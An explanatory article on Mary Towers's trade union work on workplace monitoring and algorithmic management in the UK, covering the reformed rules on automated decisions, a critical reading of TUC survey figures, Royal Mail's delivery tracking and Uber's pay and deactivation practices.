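# Mary Towers's evidence on algorithmic management and workplace surveillance in the UK

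## Mary Towers, the TUC and monitoring at work

Mary Towers is an employment lawyer who led work on artificial intelligence in the workplace at the Trades Union Congress (TUC) until May 2025. Most British trade unions belong to the TUC, a federation that reported 47 member unions and 5.3 million members in *Artificial intelligence, business and the future of the workforce*, a 2026 submission to a parliamentary committee. Her project dealt mainly with software that employers use to recruit, monitor, rate, schedule and discipline staff, and less with tools that staff use to do their own work.

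Towers began at a London law firm, moved to an education union as its in-house employment lawyer and then wrote about employment law, according to her OECD speaker biography, *Mary Towers*. She was an employment rights policy officer at the TUC, and a working group of trade unionists supported her project. She left the TUC in May 2025, according to a TUC staff profile.

Adam Cantwell-Corn and Isabella Rhodes now cover the subject. Cantwell-Corn was already an ally as head of campaigns and policy at Connected by Data, a campaign group, when the TUC included a quote from Cantwell-Corn in its 2024 press release *UK is "losing race against time" to regulate AI in the workplace*. *Building a pro-worker AI innovation strategy*, which Cantwell-Corn wrote as the TUC's policy lead for technology and AI, was published in August 2025 and covers a wider agenda, from public research funding to workers'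 share of productivity gains. Rhodes has been collecting examples of monitoring from unions and workers for the TUC's response to a government consultation in 2026.

The project's main outputs under Towers were these:

- **2020:** *Technology managing people*, a report on the experience of workers and union representatives, based on a TUC survey, commissioned polling and a review of existing research.
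- **2021:** *Technology Managing People: the Legal Implications*, a report that the TUC commissioned from the lawyers Robin Allen KC and Dee Masters.
- **March 2021:** *Dignity at Work and the AI Revolution*, a manifesto that turned the two reports into demands.
- **April 2024:** the Artificial Intelligence (Regulation and Employment Rights) Bill, a model law on high-risk decisions about workers.

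A guide for union representatives followed the manifesto. The bill has no legal force. The TUC wrote it as an example of what Parliament could pass, and in 2026 was still asking the government to put its contents into law.

Recruiter's *More consultation needed with workers on introducing AI in workplace* (2025) reported that Towers told a parliamentary group on employment in January 2025, "We are not anti-innovation", adding that innovation had to be fair and work for everyone. Two years earlier, at a TUC conference, she told the Guardian that AI could make work more satisfying, safer and fairer, according to GPA's *Calls for stricter oversight of workplace AI to protect workers*.

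Towers supports innovation on the condition that workers take part in decisions about it, beyond being briefed before launch. In an interview with the Royal Academy of Engineering, shortly before the AI Safety Summit of November 2023, she proposed that unions and employers sign collective agreements to set up an algorithm or data committee. The committee would give workers a say in developing, buying and using AI, with help from an expert hired by the employer. An agreement could also give workers a right to a trial of the technology, a role in assessing its effects and a right to reject certain applications. This last right makes her support for innovation much more conditional than the slogan suggests, since unions and employers may disagree about which applications to reject.

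She also explained why she thinks participation would help. She told the Academy that work intensification, poor health and discrimination arise partly because people at work neither know nor understand what the software is doing. If she is right, openness and consultation should remove some of the harm. They would help less when a target is too high, unless workers also have the bargaining power to lower it.

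### How monitoring becomes management

The process starts with a record, such as keystrokes or screenshots captured by a program on a laptop, webcam footage, stored telephone calls, or the location of a handheld scanner or van. The Information Commissioner's Office (ICO, 2023), the UK's data protection regulator, counts most of these as monitoring in its guidance for employers, along with fingerprint or face scans for clocking in.

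A manager with eighty staff can do little with raw records, so software condenses them. It may add up idle minutes, rank people by speed, predict who will miss a target, or flag anyone outside a set range. The results depend heavily on choices the worker never sees, such as how long a pause must last before the program counts it as idleness. Then someone, or the system itself, acts on the result with a warning, a change of shifts, a lower rate of pay or a dismissal. The TUC described the same sequence in its *Written Evidence by the Trades Union Congress (HRW0055)*, sent to Parliament in March 2023, in which technology collects data about workers, an algorithm processes the data, and the output is a decision or a nudge to behave differently.

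*Algorithmic Management and a New Generation of Rights at Work* (Atkinson and Collins, 2024), written by two academic lawyers for a think tank close to the unions, describes the well-known case of Amazon's warehouses. Handheld devices show workers which item to fetch and track their movements minute by minute. The system adds up "Time Off Task", which includes toilet and meal breaks, and ranks each person's picking speed against that of colleagues. Managers then discipline or dismiss people who rank as too slow. Atkinson and Collins conclude that the manager's job is to carry out the algorithm's recommendations rather than exercise independent judgement.

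Three terms describe parts of this process, though people use them loosely. *Workplace monitoring technologies* is the broadest. *Make Work Pay*, a UK government consultation paper of July 2026, uses it for digital tools that employers use to collect, track or analyse information about workers, or to make decisions from it. The government prefers the phrase to "surveillance", the word the TUC often uses, and includes systems without AI. *Algorithmic management* is the use of automated or partly automated systems to support or replace a manager's tasks. Atkinson and Collins make data collection and surveillance part of their definition, but the government does not, so a program that sets rotas purely from sales forecasts meets the government's definition but arguably not theirs. A *solely automated decision* is one made without meaningful human involvement.

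In an invented example, a call centre installs a program that logs how many minutes each agent spends off the phone, and a supervisor can open the log. At this stage the firm is only monitoring its staff. It then adds software that turns the log into a weekly score, compares it with past performance and recommends fewer shifts for the agents it rates lowest. One agent scores near the bottom, but her supervisor listens to some of her calls, finds that she spent the week on bereavement claims, which need long notes afterwards, and leaves her shifts unchanged. This is algorithmic management, with software producing the score and the recommendation and a person making the decision. If the software had cut her shifts and sent her the new rota by itself, the decision would have been solely automated.

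A supervisor with forty such recommendations to clear on a Friday afternoon, and no way to listen to the calls, might click "approve" on every one. The firm would still formally have a human decision-maker, but her approval would add nothing to what the software had already settled, and the agent would be no better off for it. The UK government accepts in its consultation paper that a process can begin as algorithmic management and function as solely automated decision-making if the human oversight is token or not in good faith. The worker cannot see the difference from outside, because either way she gets a new rota with a supervisor's name at the bottom.

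Some companies also record staff to train AI systems that may later do the same work, according to Cantwell-Corn and Rhodes in the summer 2026 issue of the TUC's *Workers and Machines*. They cite Meta's plan to collect data from workers' screens, which the company paused after staff objected.

### The law now in force

Britain has no single statute on monitoring at work. Employers have to work out their duties from data protection, human rights, equality, employment and health and safety law. Data protection law is the most specific of these, and it has changed since Towers left the TUC.

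In principle, it allows employers to monitor workers if they have a clear purpose and a lawful basis, collect no more information than they need, and tell workers what they are doing and why. The ICO's monitoring guidance, launched on 3 October 2023, adds that employers should choose the least intrusive means of achieving their purpose. Such guidance explains the law and shows how the regulator interprets it, but does not create new duties.

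Where monitoring is likely to put people's rights at high risk, the employer must first carry out a *data protection impact assessment*. The UK government gives profiling, biometrics and continuous monitoring as examples. The employer describes the processing, assesses whether it is necessary and proportionate, identifies the risks and sets out measures to reduce them. The employer, which is assessing its own plan, also considers whether to consult but is not obliged to do so.

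After monitoring has begun, a worker can make a *subject access request* for a copy of the personal data her employer holds about her, including data from monitoring. Under the 2025 reforms, the employer need only make a reasonable and proportionate search. The right also covers only her own data, so the call-centre agent could ask for her own scores but could not obtain everyone else's to check whether the software marks down part-timers. Towers had this sort of imbalance in mind when she told the Royal Academy of Engineering that workers need the same rights over their data as their employer, and the capacity to pool it.

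The largest recent change concerns automated decisions. Article 22 of the UK GDPR, the country's main data protection law, used to give people a right not to be subject to significant decisions made solely by automated means, unless a contract, a law or their explicit consent justified them. Section 80 of the *Data (Use and Access) Act 2025* replaced that article with four new ones. The law firm Travers Smith's briefing *UK's data protection reforms take effect* says the core reforms took effect on 5 February 2026 and calls the new regime more flexible. An official note to *Automated individual decision-making* (2018), the parallel rules for law enforcement, gives the same date.

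The text of the four articles is in the UK version of *Regulation (EU) 2016/679 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2016), the formal name of the GDPR:

- **Article 22A** defines the terms. A decision is solely automated if there is "no meaningful human involvement" in taking it, and significant if it has a legal effect on the person or a similarly significant one. Anyone judging whether the human part was meaningful must consider how far the decision rested on profiling.
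- **Article 22B** keeps tighter limits on decisions that use especially sensitive data, such as health data. These need explicit consent, or else a contractual or legal ground together with a substantial public interest. It also bars solely automated decisions that rely on a new legal basis known as "recognised legitimate interest".
- **Article 22C** sets out safeguards for every significant decision that is solely automated. The employer must give the worker information about the decision and let her make representations, obtain human intervention and contest the outcome.
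- **Article 22D** lets a minister specify by regulations, which Parliament must approve, what does or does not count as meaningful human involvement or a similarly significant effect. Ministers can also add to the safeguards.

For most workplace data, then, the law has moved from a general restriction with exceptions to a general permission with safeguards. The safeguards, in Article 22C, do not apply if the supervisor really reviewed the case, even if the score heavily influenced her decision.

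The ICO tried to define when a decision counts as human in *What does the UK GDPR say about ADM?* (2026), draft guidance on automated decision-making that it updated on 31 March. The reviewer should understand the system's logic and limits, look at the relevant data, and have both the discretion and the authority to change the result. She should review every decision before it takes effect, because spot checks leave some people with no review. An appeal afterwards may satisfy Article 22C but does not make the original decision a human one. The supervisor with forty approvals fails these tests, so the call centre must give its agent all the safeguards.

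Two of the ICO's examples come from the workplace. In the first, a factory's algorithm predicts a worker's productivity and sets their pay rate for each shift without anyone reviewing it, which is a solely automated decision with significant effects. In the second, a clocking-in system flags repeated lateness, but the decision to issue a warning is not solely automated because an HR manager reviews the data first.

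A harder case between them is a system that only applies a simple rule a person fixed in advance. Under the draft, such a system makes no decision of its own; the ICO's example is a shop that has chosen which payment cards to accept. An employer might argue the same of a rule that automatically takes away a worker's overtime after three late arrivals. The lateness example does not settle this, because a manager steps in. The ICO took comments on the draft until 29 May 2026, according to Freeths' *ICO consults on updated automated decision making and profiling guidance*, and said it would use them to prepare the final version.

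Human rights law fills some of the gaps in data protection law. Article 8 of the European Convention on Human Rights protects private and family life, and the Human Rights Act 1998 requires public employers to respect that right, as well as private employers when they carry out public functions. Other private employers, such as warehouse companies and retailers, have no such direct duty. The right is also qualified, so a court has to weigh the intrusion against the employer's reasons. In the passages of their 2021 report that the TUC sent to Parliament, Allen and Masters judged Article 8 adequate in principle to protect workers from intrusive AI. But they found no binding guidance on when a given use of the technology infringes it or how employers should strike the balance. They also found no legal tool that gives workers a positive right to keep work communications out of their private time.

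Employers remain responsible under the Equality Act 2010 for discriminatory results that their software produces, and a dismissal must be fair whether or not a score prompted it. Health and safety law may in some circumstances require an employer to consult workers about a system. Otherwise, the UK government strongly encourages consultation on monitoring as good practice but does not require it. The TUC has asked for a statutory duty to consult since its 2021 manifesto.

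## What the TUC's polls found about monitoring

The TUC's case that monitoring is widespread and growing depends mostly on three online surveys that the research company BritainThinks carried out for it between 2018 and 2021. In each survey, a majority of workers reported some form of monitoring, though the 2018 question differed from the later ones.

| Fieldwork | Sample | What respondents reported | Result |
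|---|---|---|---|
| 18–21 May 2018 | 1,099 people in work, out of 2,100 UK adults | Monitoring is likely to be taking place in their workplace | 56% |
| 31 July–5 August 2020 | 2,133 workers in England and Wales | They have experienced at least one listed form of monitoring | 53% |
| 14–20 December 2021 | 2,209 workers in England and Wales | They have been subject to some form of monitoring in their current or most recent job | 60% |

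The 2018 figure of 56% comes from the TUC's *I'll be watching you*. BritainThinks asked, "How likely is it that workplace monitoring is taking place in your workplace?" A receptionist who knows there are cameras in the warehouse could truthfully answer "very likely", even if nobody monitors her. The answer also depended on prompting. When BritainThinks showed the same people a list of practices, the TUC reports, 72% thought at least one was fairly or very likely to be in use where they worked, and 41% thought at least one was very likely. All three figures come from one survey in one week, and any of them could be used as its headline.

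The TUC's press release recast the 56% as workers who "believe they are currently monitored by their boss". The BBC's *Half of staff fear workplace monitoring, says TUC* used nearly the same words, but added the word "fear" in its headline. The TUC later said that the 49% who had thought email monitoring likely in their workplace "believed they experienced it".

The 2020 and 2021 results concern the respondent's own experience, so the fall from 56% to 53% is no evidence that monitoring declined. In its headline on the 2021 result, the TUC said that most workers had experienced surveillance "in the past year", but the text underneath refers to their current or most recent job, which for many people began long before 2021. The mistake probably came from the comparison with the 2020 poll, since the rise between the two polls did happen over roughly a year. The TUC's *Workers say no to increased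 surveillance since COVID-19* repeats it in the opening line.

### Whether the rise from 53% to 60% is real

If BritainThinks had drawn its 2,209 workers at random, the 95% margin of error on the 60% would be 1.96 × √(0.6 × 0.4 ÷ 2,209), or about two percentage points either way. The margin on the change between the two polls would be about three points, so the seven-point rise could be anything from four points to ten, and chance alone would very rarely produce it.

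The rises for particular practices are less certain. Reports of employers monitoring staff devices rose from 20% to 24%, with a margin of error of about two and a half points on the change. Reports of monitored phone calls rose from 11% to 14%, with a margin of about two points. Because the TUC published whole percentages, the unrounded rise for phone calls could be as small as two points, which is barely distinguishable from no change.

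These calculations understate the polls' uncertainty, because BritainThinks did not draw a random sample. People who answer surveys online may spend more of their working day at a computer, and so be more exposed to device monitoring or quicker to notice it. The TUC says BritainThinks weighted the 2020 answers by age, gender, socioeconomic grade, working hours and job security to match the workforce of England and Wales. Weighting corrects only for those characteristics, and it usually widens the margin of error. If it reduced the effective size of the 2021 sample by a third, a two-point margin would become two and a half.

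The change from 2020 to 2021 is more reliable than either year's figure, because BritainThinks used the same sampling criteria both times and a constant bias would largely cancel out. The cause of the change is less clear. The 2020 poll took place in the first summer of the pandemic, and its sample included people on furlough or recently made redundant. More employers may have started monitoring by December 2021, as the TUC argues, but workers had also had another year to notice it or read about it.

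In the TUC's 2020 poll, 15% of respondents agreed that monitoring had increased since the pandemic began. In December 2021, 28% agreed, as did 36% of those aged 18 to 34. These impressions are consistent with the TUC's argument, though only a minority of respondents shared them.

### Keystrokes, webcams and location tracking

A worker who objects to webcam monitoring may never have experienced it, and press coverage of the polls easily runs the two together. The TUC's published results separate as follows:

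| Practice | Workers who reported it or thought it likely | Workers who found it unacceptable (2018) |
|---|---|---|
| Keystroke monitoring | Only within the figure for devices: 20% in 2020, 24% in 2021 | 57% |
| Webcams on individual work computers | No percentage in the TUC's discussion of the results | About two-thirds |
| Location tracking by handheld or wearable device | 23% thought it likely in their workplace (2018); 4% of white workers and 8% of Black, Asian and minority ethnic workers reported it (2021) | 67% |
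| Facial recognition | 15% thought it likely in their workplace (2018); 1% reported its use to monitor mood or expression (2020) | 76% |

The device figure combines emails, browsing history and typing, so it does not give a separate share for keystroke monitoring. CCTV was the most common form of monitoring in 2020, at 25%, but data on CCTV cannot substitute for data on webcams. Only around a third of workers objected to CCTV in 2018, and the TUC suggests this is because CCTV films everyone from a distance rather than one person's face.

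The figures for location tracking and facial recognition show how much the 2018 question inflated the results. The later figures are probably lower because many people in 2018 guessed that such devices were in use somewhere in the building, and far fewer could later report them from experience. Employers are very unlikely to have abandoned most of their tracking devices within three years.

The TUC's 2020 report quotes a YouGov poll on remote working commissioned by Prospect, a union for professional and technical staff. The poll found that 66% of workers were uncomfortable with keystroke monitoring, 74% with electronic tracking on wearable devices and 80% with monitoring by camera. These figures are useful to an employer who is thinking of buying the software, but they don't measure how many employers have already bought it.

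The TUC also ran its own survey in 2020, which it warned at the time was not representative. Unions circulated the questionnaire to their members through newsletters, websites and social media, and 940 workers responded, most of them union members and a disproportionate number from education. Among those who answered the relevant question, 27% said their employer screened their communications, 15% reported tracking devices, 13% desktop monitoring and 8% social media screening. In its March 2023 evidence to Parliament, the TUC repeated the 27%, 13% and 8% figures as findings about "workers surveyed", shortly after quoting the BritainThinks poll, but did not repeat the warning.

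The 53% and 60% also don't measure algorithmic management, since a shop assistant who knows about the CCTV over the till counts the same as a picker whose handheld device times every item. In 2020 BritainThinks asked about some practices closer to automated management, and the numbers were much lower: 4% of workers had received ratings generated automatically from data about them, and 7% had experienced software that screened CVs. Workers might well not notice either practice, but the TUC has much firmer polling evidence that employers monitor their staff than that software manages them.

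### Sectors, ethnicity and disability

Workers in financial services (74%), wholesale and retail (73%) and utilities (73%) were the most likely to report monitoring in 2021. Recorded calls and shop cameras could explain much of this. The utilities figure is uncertain because the industry employs few people. If 40 respondents worked in utilities, the margin of error would be about 14 points either way.

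The TUC gave Parliament the 2021 results by ethnicity and disability. Black, Asian and minority ethnic workers were more likely than white workers to say that their employer monitored all their activities (33% against 19%), that handheld or wearable devices recorded their exact location and movements (8% against 4%), and that facial recognition was used to monitor mood and expression (5% against 1%).

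The TUC's evidence does not give the size of each group. Suppose 250 of the 2,209 respondents came from ethnic minorities. The 14-point gap on total monitoring would then be well above its margin of error of about six points, but the four-point gap on location tracking would only just exceed its margin of three and a half. The 5% of them who reported facial recognition would be twelve or thirteen people, so a few misread questions could noticeably change that figure.

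The TUC's 2020 report said that its sample was too small to show any pattern by ethnicity. The 2021 sample had only 76 more people, and the TUC described the sampling criteria as the same. In 2018, the groups hardly differed, with 57% of minority ethnic workers and 56% of white workers thinking monitoring likely in their workplace. That question was about the workplace rather than the individual worker, so the results do not contradict each other, but one poll with a clear gap is weak evidence for a claim about the whole workforce.

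A gap could also arise because ethnic groups tend to do different jobs, and the TUC's percentages do not adjust for occupation. In *Black employees are at highest risk of being targeted by worker surveillance*, the Institute for Public Policy Research (IPPR), a think tank, reasoned that intrusive monitoring is more likely in roles with low autonomy, low skill and no union, and that Black workers are more likely to hold such roles: 26% are in low-autonomy roles, 42% are in low-skill roles and 73% are outside a union. This is a plausible reason for the TUC's result but does not independently confirm it, because IPPR inferred the risk from the kind of job and did not measure monitoring.

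The evidence on disability is somewhat better because two polls found more monitoring among disabled workers. In 2020, 68% of disabled workers reported at least one form of monitoring, against 53% of all workers. In 2021, 39% of people with a severe disability or condition said that their employer monitored everything they did, compared with 21% of people with no disability. The figure for a broader group that the TUC labels "severe/moderate" was 24%, close to that for people with no disability. The results for facial recognition were similar, at 7% for the severe group and 2% for each of the other two. Any large difference therefore seems to concern people with severe disabilities, presumably the smallest group.

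There is a similar gap between workers on insecure contracts and other workers. In 2020, a third of those on insecure contracts told BritainThinks that their employer monitored their activities at all times.

### Support for compulsory consultation

The TUC reported that support for a legal duty to consult workers before introducing monitoring rose from 75% in 2020 to 82% in 2021, and called this support "significant and growing". It was 79% in the 2018 poll, so support was high throughout and rose by only three points between 2018 and 2021.

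The 2018 and 2020 questions also went further than consultation. In 2020, 75% of respondents agreed that the law should make employers "consult and agree" any new monitoring with workers before enforcing it. If employers only had to consult, they could listen to workers and then go ahead anyway. The TUC's summaries of this result sometimes leave out the requirement to agree, which makes the finding sound weaker than it was. However, BritainThinks presented this as a statement to agree or disagree with, a format that tends to attract agreement, and did not mention costs or delays.

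In practice, only 29% of workers polled in 2020 said their employer consulted staff about new forms of monitoring. The share who felt able to challenge and stop monitoring that made them uncomfortable fell from 38% in 2018 to 27% in 2020.

Yet 54% were comfortable with the current level of monitoring at their own workplace, and 37% thought that it benefited them by providing a fair record of what happened. People can be comfortable with existing monitoring and still want a say over new systems. In the 2018 results, workers who thought three or more forms of monitoring very likely in their workplace were the most likely to see more benefits than downsides (42%, compared with 15% of those who thought monitoring unlikely). But people with experience of monitoring were also more likely to expect damage to trust and to want compulsory consultation.

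Towers used newer figures when she spoke to the parliamentary group on employment in January 2025. Recruiter reported her as saying that about 70% of workers wanted employers to consult staff before introducing new technology, and that about 70% opposed using AI in high-risk decisions such as whether someone gets or loses a job. The likely source is a YouGov poll of 1,451 working adults on 4–5 April 2024, which the TUC published with its model bill. Her first figure matches the 69% in that poll who supported consultation. Her second is closest to the 71% who opposed using AI in decisions about performance and bonuses, and it understates opposition to using AI in hiring (77%) and firing (86%).

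YouGov's 69% does not show a fall from BritainThinks's 82%, because YouGov asked about new technologies such as AI and BritainThinks asked about monitoring. A Survation poll for the TUC in July 2025 was even less directly about monitoring. HRreview's *Majority fear AI will threaten jobs, TUC poll finds* reports that 51% of the public worried that new technology could threaten their job or worsen their terms, and 50% wanted workers and unions to have an equal say with business.

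### Workers' beliefs and other surveys

All these prevalence figures depend on what workers know. They may overstate monitoring when people assume that software on their laptop is recording them because it could. One office worker in Manchester told the 2018 researchers, "Obviously they monitor you, everywhere does, doesn't it?" The figures understate monitoring when workers can't see it. A respondent to the TUC's 2020 survey felt that nobody was monitoring remote work, but added, "how would I know if I was?" People may overestimate the use of familiar tools such as email checks and miss a score that a program calculates in the background.

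Asking employers does not entirely solve this. After the 2018 poll, a man in Norfolk told the BBC that he had asked staff to install what he thought was time management software. He removed it when he found that it tracked all their browsing and could photograph them every ten minutes. Before he found this out, he would have told a pollster in good faith that he did not monitor his staff.

The UK government acknowledged the uncertainty in its July 2026 consultation paper, which said that estimates of monitoring since the pandemic ranged from 20% to 85%. It attributed the spread to differences in definitions, technologies, sectors and awareness, but did not list differences in whom the pollsters asked. The paper links to a Prospect survey of tech workers and a news article about the 85% of UK employers who admit to spying on staff, so the top of the range seems to be a share of employers.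 That share cannot be compared directly with a share of workers, because a firm with thousands of workers counts as only one employer. In the TUC's 2018 poll, 69% of workers at employers with 250 or more staff thought monitoring was likely, compared with 41% at those with ten or fewer.

The government appears to make this mistake too. As evidence of growth, it cites a 2025 survey of managers in which one in three organisations actively monitored employees' digital activity, "up from 1 in 5 employers" in research by the ICO in 2023. Two paragraphs later, it describes the ICO's respondents as people who "suspected" monitoring in their workplace, of whom 40% believed it concerned timekeeping and access and 25% work emails and messages. This wording implies that the ICO surveyed members of the public rather than employers. If so, the government has compared people's suspicions about any kind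 of monitoring with managers' knowledge of digital monitoring, and the two figures are not evidence of a trend.

The consultation asked respondents which kinds of monitoring took place where they worked, with separate options for location tracking, digital activity, biometrics and individual video, which is more useful than a single total. But people chose whether to respond, as in the TUC's own 2020 survey, so the answers can describe monitoring practices but not establish how common they are.

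## Automated scheduling, pay and discipline in delivery and gig work

Most of the evidence on what employers do with the data they collect comes from individual cases, since the TUC's polls cannot show this. Towers gathered only a small part of that evidence. Her project published a report in 2020, and she put an argument about drivers' pay to a committee of MPs in May 2023. Another committee revealed the details of Royal Mail's tracking, and researchers at Oxford University analysed Uber's pay records. The TUC published its fullest testimony from drivers and couriers in 2026, after Towers had left.

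### Handheld devices in postal and warehouse work

Royal Mail's delivery staff carry a Postal Digital Assistant (PDA), a scanner with GPS. A system called Outdoor Actuals turns its data into a map of each worker's round, which managers can see the next day. Yellow dots mark where the worker stood still, with bigger dots for longer stops. The system also logs when the worker leaves the delivery office and returns. A manager, rather than the software, then decides whether to ask about a long stop or move work to another route.

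Royal Mail introduced this technology with the consent of the Communication Workers Union (CWU), which represents postal workers. In 2018 the TUC cited their agreement as a good example. Under the agreement, the technology would not be used as "a disciplinary tool" or add to the evidence available to managers for disciplinary action.

Five years later, MPs recalled Royal Mail's executives to testify under oath after nearly 1,500 messages from around the country cast doubt on their earlier answers. The transcript, the Business, Energy and Industrial Strategy Committee's *Oral evidence* (2023), describes a bar chart from one delivery office comparing how many minutes individual workers had stood still on 13 February. A whiteboard in another office listed workers and their delivery speeds beside the words "don't get caught". One worker wrote that managers were using PDA data to discipline staff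 and calling them in daily. A delivery office manager wrote that more senior managers asked for names and wanted repeat cases to go through the conduct procedure.

Simon Thompson, then Royal Mail's chief executive, replied that the displays breached company policy and that the data served to balance work between routes. He had found only 16 conduct cases in three months that referred to the data, out of 3.6 million delivery rounds. Very few rounds would lead to a conduct case in any event, so the share of conduct cases that referred to the data would be more informative, but Thompson did not give the total number of cases. The 16 cases also exclude informal conversations about performance, which many of the workers were complaining about.

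The executives disagreed about what the union had accepted. Thompson said managers could not use the data in any form of performance management. Ricky McAulay, the operations development director, said the agreement provided for a follow-up conversation about an excessively long stop. Keith Williams, who chaired the parent company, recalled agreeing that the data would not be the *sole* source of information for discipline. That would let a manager use the map against a worker if there was other evidence too, but the wording quoted by the TUC seems to rule this out. The World Socialist Web Site (2024), a partisan source, says a later agreement between Royal Mail and the CWU allows the use of PDAs in performance management, which, if true, weakens the safeguard that the TUC praised.

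Thompson also defended the yellow dots as part of a duty of care, since a long stop might mean someone was in difficulty. Andrew Pakes of the union Prospect made a stronger case for location tracking when he gave evidence beside Towers in May 2023 (Hansard, *Data Protection and Digital Information (No. 2) Bill*, 2023). Some Prospect members work alone outdoors in risky places. If one stops answering the phone, both the union and the employer want to know where that person is, and Prospect had negotiated GPS tracking in some workplaces for that reason. The union objected to employers using the same data in performance reviews, where a manager might remark on how long someone spends in the same café each lunchtime.

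Pakes's example is a good reason not to treat location tracking as harmful in itself, but it depends on employers keeping the two uses apart when the same data serves both. The TUC's 2018 researchers heard of employers who began tracking vehicles for insurance and then used the data to measure performance. Pakes himself told MPs that Prospect had increasingly seen employers use data from building entry systems, emails and tracking software to discipline people. At Royal Mail, someone put up the bar chart despite a written agreement separating the two uses.

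The CWU has nevertheless continued to sign such agreements. In June 2026 it accepted Outdoor Actuals at Parcelforce, Royal Mail's parcels arm, according to the CWU Eastern No5 Branch's *Joint Statement* (2026). Managers can review the map with a driver after the route, "primarily as a coaching and feedback tool", but may not track individual performance in real time.

The union was much more critical in its evidence to the government's consultation, summarised that October in the CWU Eastern No5 Branch's *CWU response to government consultation on workplace monitoring technologies* (2026). It called its experience of workplace surveillance "overwhelmingly negative" and said employers frequently used the technology mainly to intensify work, scrutinise performance and increase control. It accepted that monitoring could help with safety, training and fraud prevention, but described good examples,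 such as location-based hazard warnings, as exceptions. The summary has no figures or cases from Royal Mail, so it adds little to the 2023 evidence beyond the union's judgement. The two positions are compatible. The CWU negotiates limits where it can, and wants a legal duty to consult because other employers can refuse to negotiate.

Software ranks pickers by speed in Amazon's warehouses. Garfield Hylton, who works at the Coventry warehouse, told the Big Issue that the scanners often get things wrong. He does the extra work of keeping a personal log in case a manager challenges his performance. Another UK Amazon worker, whom Fairwork (2025) calls Aleah, said that the warehouse robots were so fast that they sometimes left no chance to breathe. These two accounts can't establish how often scanners fail or how Amazon sets its targets.

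### Jobs, pay and deactivation on the apps

Postal workers can explain to a manager why they stopped, but drivers and couriers on apps often deal only with software. It records where they are, which jobs they accept and, in Uber's case, how sharply they turn and brake. It also offers them work at a given price and can lock them out of their accounts.

Eleven gig workers describe working under algorithmic management in the TUC's *The human price of dynamic pay* (2026). Tim Sharp wrote the report using material from academics at Nottingham Trent University and from Worker Info Exchange, a campaign group for gig workers. Mehmet, an Uber driver in London, has about six seconds to accept or refuse each job. Mohammed, who drives in Lincoln, woke up to find his account no longer worked. An automated message listed 20 possible reasons but not which one applied, and he was off the app for a year before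 a union helped him get back on.

Workers also have theories about how the apps set pay. Claude, a courier in the Midlands, thinks the app learns the lowest pay each person will accept, so anyone who keeps accepting £3 will keep getting offers of £3. Mohammed waits further from likely pickups because he believes the app will offer him £7 for a job that pays a nearby driver £3.90. Neither can inspect the software, and Mohammed's higher offer could simply be payment for the longer drive to the passenger rather than the result of a judgement about him.

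The evidence on deactivation is firmer. In October 2023 a Dutch court ordered Uber to pay €584,000 in penalties for failing to comply with an earlier ruling, according to Eurofound's *Amsterdam Court of Appeal rules Uber violated data protection rights* (2023). The case concerned the automated dismissal of two drivers, one from the UK and one from Portugal. In August 2026 the Dutch data protection authority fined Uber €825 million for using automated systems to deactivate drivers' accounts without adequate notice, according to the Irish Examiner's *Uber drivers launch European class action over ‘soulless’ and ‘scary’ AI algorithm*. Uber said it would appeal.

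The class action in that headline, led by Worker Info Exchange, also alleges that Uber sets pay and allocates work through unlawful automated decisions. Uber has categorically rejected this, according to MLex's *Uber faces GDPR lawsuit over AI pay algorithm for drivers* (2026).

### Whether the algorithm pays some groups less

Towers had raised a related suspicion in May 2023. Asked about gig work, she told MPs that drivers may receive different rates for exactly the same driving time because the algorithm has calculated "how long certain groups of people are likely to wait" before accepting a job. She said such an algorithm could reproduce existing pay inequalities based on gender or race. She described this as a possibility and cited no source in her answer.

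Her argument requires that the software predicts how long a driver will hold out for a better offer, that the price depends on that prediction, and that the predictions differ between groups. If two drivers were equally close to a passenger, the app would offer £12 to the one who usually refuses low-paid jobs and £9 to the one who usually takes them. If women more often had to fit their driving around school hours, and so took whatever came up, they would get more of the £9 offers even though the app had no record of anyone's sex.

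The best evidence for testing this comes from *Not Even Nice Work If You Can Get It*, by Binns, Stein and colleagues (2025). They worked with Worker Info Exchange, which made subject access requests to Uber on behalf of 258 UK drivers. The replies covered more than 1.5 million trips between 2016 and 2024, and the data came from Uber's own systems rather than drivers' memories or screenshots. The researchers compared pay before and after February 2023, when Uber began to introduce "dynamic pricing". Before then, passengers paid by time and distance, and Uber took a fixed commission. Under the new system, the passenger's fare and the driver's pay vary independently, and Uber's share changes from trip to trip.

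| Measure | Before dynamic pricing | After |
|---|---|---|
| Driver's pay per hour logged in and available, adjusted for inflation | £22.20 | £19.06 |
| Driver's pay per hour en route or on a trip, adjusted for inflation | £37.01 | £35.91 |
| Uber's median share of the fare | 25% | 29% |
| Uber's mean share of the fare | 25% | 25% |
| Uber's revenue per driver hour on a trip, after paying the driver | £8.47 | £11.70 |

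Drivers' hourly pay fell by about 14%, from over £22 to just over £19, before the costs of fuel, insurance and their vehicles. These figures include time spent waiting for jobs, as did an employment tribunal's definition of drivers' working time. On Uber's narrower definition, which excludes waiting, pay fell by only 3%. Dividing one measure by the other suggests that drivers were busy for about 60% of their logged-in time before the change and 53% after it. Most of the fall therefore came from longer waits, not lower pay for driving. The new algorithm may have lengthened the waits, but so could the recruitment of more drivers, which drivers complained about to the researchers.

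Binns and colleagues acknowledge that they cannot separate the effect of dynamic pricing from the effects of changes in demand, traffic or the size of the workforce. The UK has roughly 100,000 Uber drivers, and those who volunteered for the study may also have had more trouble with the company than most.

Of the 114 drivers with records throughout the year before and the year after, 93 earned less per hour and 21 earned more. The paper describes this group's average fall as larger than the whole sample's, but the published figures show a smaller one. The group's average hourly earnings fell by £1.45, from £18.52 to £17.07, while the whole sample's fell by £3.14. This is probably because the researchers adjusted only the whole-sample figures for inflation.

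The rise in commission from 25% to 29% is a rise in the median. The mean stayed at 25%, which fits Uber's statement that its average share has been stable. But the researchers found that Uber takes a larger share of expensive trips, so it can keep more money overall at the same average percentage. For example, if it keeps 10% of a £10 fare and 40% of a £40 fare, its average percentage is 25%, but it collects £17 out of £50, compared with £12.50 at a flat 25%. This helps explain how Uber's revenue per driver hour, after paying the driver, rose by 38%. Inflation may account for part of that increase, since the researchers mention no adjustment for it and the two periods are up to four years apart. In its 2026 evidence to Parliament, the TUC quoted the 29% but not the unchanged mean.

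To test how predictable pay was, the researchers trained statistical models on one year's trips and used them to predict the next year's pay. They scored the models on a scale where 1 is perfect and anything below 0 is worse than guessing the average every time. A model trained on 2021 scored 0.84 on 2022, but one trained on 2022 scored −54 on 2023, so drivers' experience had become a poor guide to what a trip would pay. A model trained on 2023 scored 0.89 on 2024, so pay had settled into a new pattern that drivers might eventually learn. Sharp's summary for the TUC, that "predictability collapsed", leaves out this recovery.

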